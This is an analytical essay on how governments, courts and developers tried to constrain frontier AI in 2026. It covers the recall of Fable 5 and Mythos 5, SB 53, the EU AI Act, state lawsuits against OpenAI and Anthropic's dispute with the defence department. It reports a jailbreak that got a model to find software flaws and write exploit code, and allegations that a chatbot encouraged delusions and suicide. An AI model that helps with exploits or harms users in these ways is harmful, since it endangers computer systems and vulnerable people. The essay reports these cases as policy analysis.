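On 2 June Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together. The order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

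Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force two models off the market.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
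| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Anthropic restores access the next day |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

The order to Anthropic followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut them all off.

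Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* infers that the government probably relied on a 2018 law under which it can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The government often uses this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but barring every foreigner from a product was unprecedented.

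Anthropic had already been cooperating. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before the release, when the voluntary framework did not yet exist. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

### What the order gained and lost

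To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised government testers staff, computing power and earlier access to its models and safeguards. Some of these promises continued existing work, so not all of them resulted from the order.

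Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Severity on this scale depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Governments had no such agreed standard in June, when they had to decide whether one jailbreak justified a recall.

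The order probably did little for security in the short term. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but the government has not published evidence against it. An attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to one of the other models the same day.

Customers lost access for 18 days. Mythos users, who were defending computer systems with it, lost access for at least two weeks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

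The order could also discourage companies from sharing safety findings. Amazon develops its own AI models, and if a competitor's report can take a model off the market, developers have a reason to hide jailbreaks of their models, while rivals have a reason to exaggerate them.

### A licence in all but name

The order to Anthropic also gave the government influence over OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that Altman called this "bad news" and that Axios reported government approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

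Adam Conner argues in that analysis that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. The administration now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for Lawfare, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction could shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found serious weaknesses in American models.

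Under the June order, a developer does not formally need permission to release a model, but the government may withdraw the model afterwards under rules that nobody outside the government can read. This may be worse for the developer than needing a licence, because a developer with a licence at least knows when it has done enough. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry began to long for Biden-style regulation.

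Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order created the right structure but should have made it mandatory. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wants testing to stay voluntary because it expects any regulatory choke point to "become a tool of political power".

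### Laws that began as voluntary practice

Legislators have had more success turning existing practice into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

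Most of this resembles what companies had promised at Seoul, but a late or missing report can now lead to a penalty, while in 2025 Google and xAI faced only criticism. Each company still writes its own framework, so punishing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less.

The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. SB 53 therefore works mainly by giving the public, courts and employees information they can use.

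Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he preferred to start with disclosure because, when the dangers were still unclear, detailed rules could easily have missed the most important ones. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding tests.

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

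Although Meta refused to sign, it must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. European officials can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to $750 million for a company with revenue of $25 billion. A company that stays out of a purely voluntary agreement faces no such penalty.

### Suing after the harm

Lawsuits can punish a developer even without an AI-specific law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections"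 and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

Such suits can make a developer pay for harm it might otherwise ignore, and they can make internal documents public. They work better for injuries to identifiable people than for catastrophes, which could cost far more than any company could pay. Suits over misleading safety claims may also lead companies to make fewer claims without making their products safer.

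### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval to fly. Outside experts would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers would be either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

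The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress seemed weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November principles would let states go further than a federal law.

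Anthropic's experience in June helps explain why it wanted the government to prove its case in court. But an *imminent* catastrophe is hard to prove. Officials might suspect that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon without knowing of anyone about to try. By the time they could prove the danger was imminent, it might be too late for withdrawing the model to help.

### When a developer refuses the government

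Developers can also pressure governments. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

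According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so its only real protection was to refuse the contract.

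On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

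Two federal courts, applying different laws, have reached different conclusions about the label. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the military was running it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so.

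By refusing, Anthropic avoided approving two uses of Claude it considered unsafe and forced the government to defend its response in court. But the government still found another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised the same concerns, and the Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems about a day after the government acted against Anthropic. A developer that refuses alone may therefore have more effect on who supplies the technology than on how the government uses it.

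Anthropic could afford to refuse. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, nearly 5,000 times the value of the lost agreement. A small company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had more trouble replacing them. But antitrust lawyers might have called a joint refusal an illegal boycott.

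### Leaving, staying and asking for a ban

Frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people, who can refuse to work for them. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the danger surged. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

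In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged others to resign too. Resignations can deprive a company of people it needs or warn the public. The loss to the company is small if one person leaves and it hires a replacement, perhaps someone less worried about safety, but it grows if many leave together. Even one resignation can do a lot to warn the public, especially if the person saw a problem at first hand and can describe it.

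The case for staying is that safety depends on how people build AI. Amodei uses his "race to the top" argument to defend Anthropic's place at the frontier in this way, and a similar argument applies to a careful employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he judges current models to be low-risk. His disagreement with Coxon therefore seems to be partly about where a worried person can do the most good.

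Staying helps only if managers listen. Anthropic's use of outside evaluators and its postponement of a training run suggest that careful people there have some influence, but OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the July break-ins. An employee whose specific warnings have changed nothing has a stronger reason to leave than one who only fears being ignored. Employees who stay can also organise. The 1,200 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" drew attention partly because they still worked for the companies they wanted to slow down.

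In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement, signed by Bengio, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A national ban would stop companies from replacing workers who refuse to build it, but it would bind foreign developers only through an agreement or a threat.

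### Does pressure provoke resistance?

Richard Ngo's essay offers a warning to everyone who tries to restrain AI developers. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* makes three claims:

1. People working on AI safety tend to pursue power, such as money and political influence, whatever their motives. Ngo thinks they do this more than most campaigners do because they feel great urgency, focus on results and concentrate on elites.
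2. Society resists groups that appear to be gaining power. Outsiders cannot easily tell good motives from bad, so they often look at who would end up in control. Ngo gives the example of a movement for faster AI development that grew up around freely available models.
3. The stakes will rise. As more people understand how much power AI could bring, safety campaigners will face opponents who are much better at political struggles.

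Ngo does not conclude that seeking influence is always wrong. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that keep power from concentrating, and supporting competent decision-makers even if they are not yet worried about AI. He also warns against believing that one must *ensure* a good outcome, because this belief encourages people to control others, whose resistance then seems to justify more control.

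One reply is that resistance is unavoidable. Environmental rules make polluters pay for damage they used to ignore, so polluters fight them regardless of how campaigners behave. A later review of Ngo's essay argues that almost any prominent issue in the United States now divides voters by party. Campaigners then have to choose between attracting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding polarisation.

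Another reply is that someone who asks a government to restrict AI gains little personal power from it. But opponents may object if the same small circle of specialists would advise on which models to allow. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and the company could benefit if campaigners became less demanding. He disclosed this, and acknowledged that AI companies seek power too.

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department supports both sides. Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military, which is the reaction Ngo predicts when an unelected group tries to limit someone else's choices. But the conflict happened even though Amodei had presented his limits "with tremendous respect and deference" and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Ngo's advice about legitimacy may matter more than his advice about manner, since a limit passed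 by Congress would have been much harder to describe as one company's attempt to dictate to an elected government.

### When compulsion does better

Partnership works well when developers gain little by defecting, as with warnings about jailbreaks, but compulsion works better when the gain is large. A penalty deters a company from breaking a rule only if dF > G, where d is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the company's gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that releasing a model a month early, without the required tests, is worth $500 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter the company even if detection were certain. A European fine of $750 million would deter it if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. A power to withdraw the model can work without a large fine, because withdrawal removes much of the gain.

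Compulsion also works better than voluntary promises when one holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. If six developers each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is 53 per cent. If a law raises each developer's chance to 98 per cent, the chance that all six comply rises to 89 per cent. The law reassures companies that would hold back if they could trust the others. But it applies only to developers within the government's power, so a national limit on training still leaves Moonshot and Alibaba free to continue.

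Officials must also be able to detect a breach. They can easily tell whether a company has released a model or published a report, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it has trained a model slightly longer than the law allows or used one for forbidden research. To enforce limits that are hard to check, officials need the evaluators, employees and records that partnership has begun to provide, and a legal right of access in case a company withdraws its consent.

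That dependence creates a risk that companies will conceal problems. A company that expects a recall may test less thoroughly, record less or stop telling outsiders about its failures. If the rules apply only to released models, it may keep its most dangerous models for internal use. Legislators can reduce this risk by punishing a hidden incident much more heavily than a reported one, and by applying the rules to internal use too.

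Compelling developers can also take AI away from people who use it for protection. The June order took Mythos away from people defending computer systems and, as Anthropic described it, would also have barred foreign government testers. A narrower order could have blocked the technique Amazon reported, or exempted trusted testers and defenders, while the investigation continued.

Arbitrary use is the hardest risk to remove, because an official who can stop a dangerous model can also punish a critic or favour a friend. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Requiring the government to prove its case fully before it blocks a model would prevent many abuses but could leave a dangerous model in use for months. A law could instead let the government block a model at once for, say,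 14 days, and require it to publish its reasons and persuade a judge before extending the order. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in court by 26 June.
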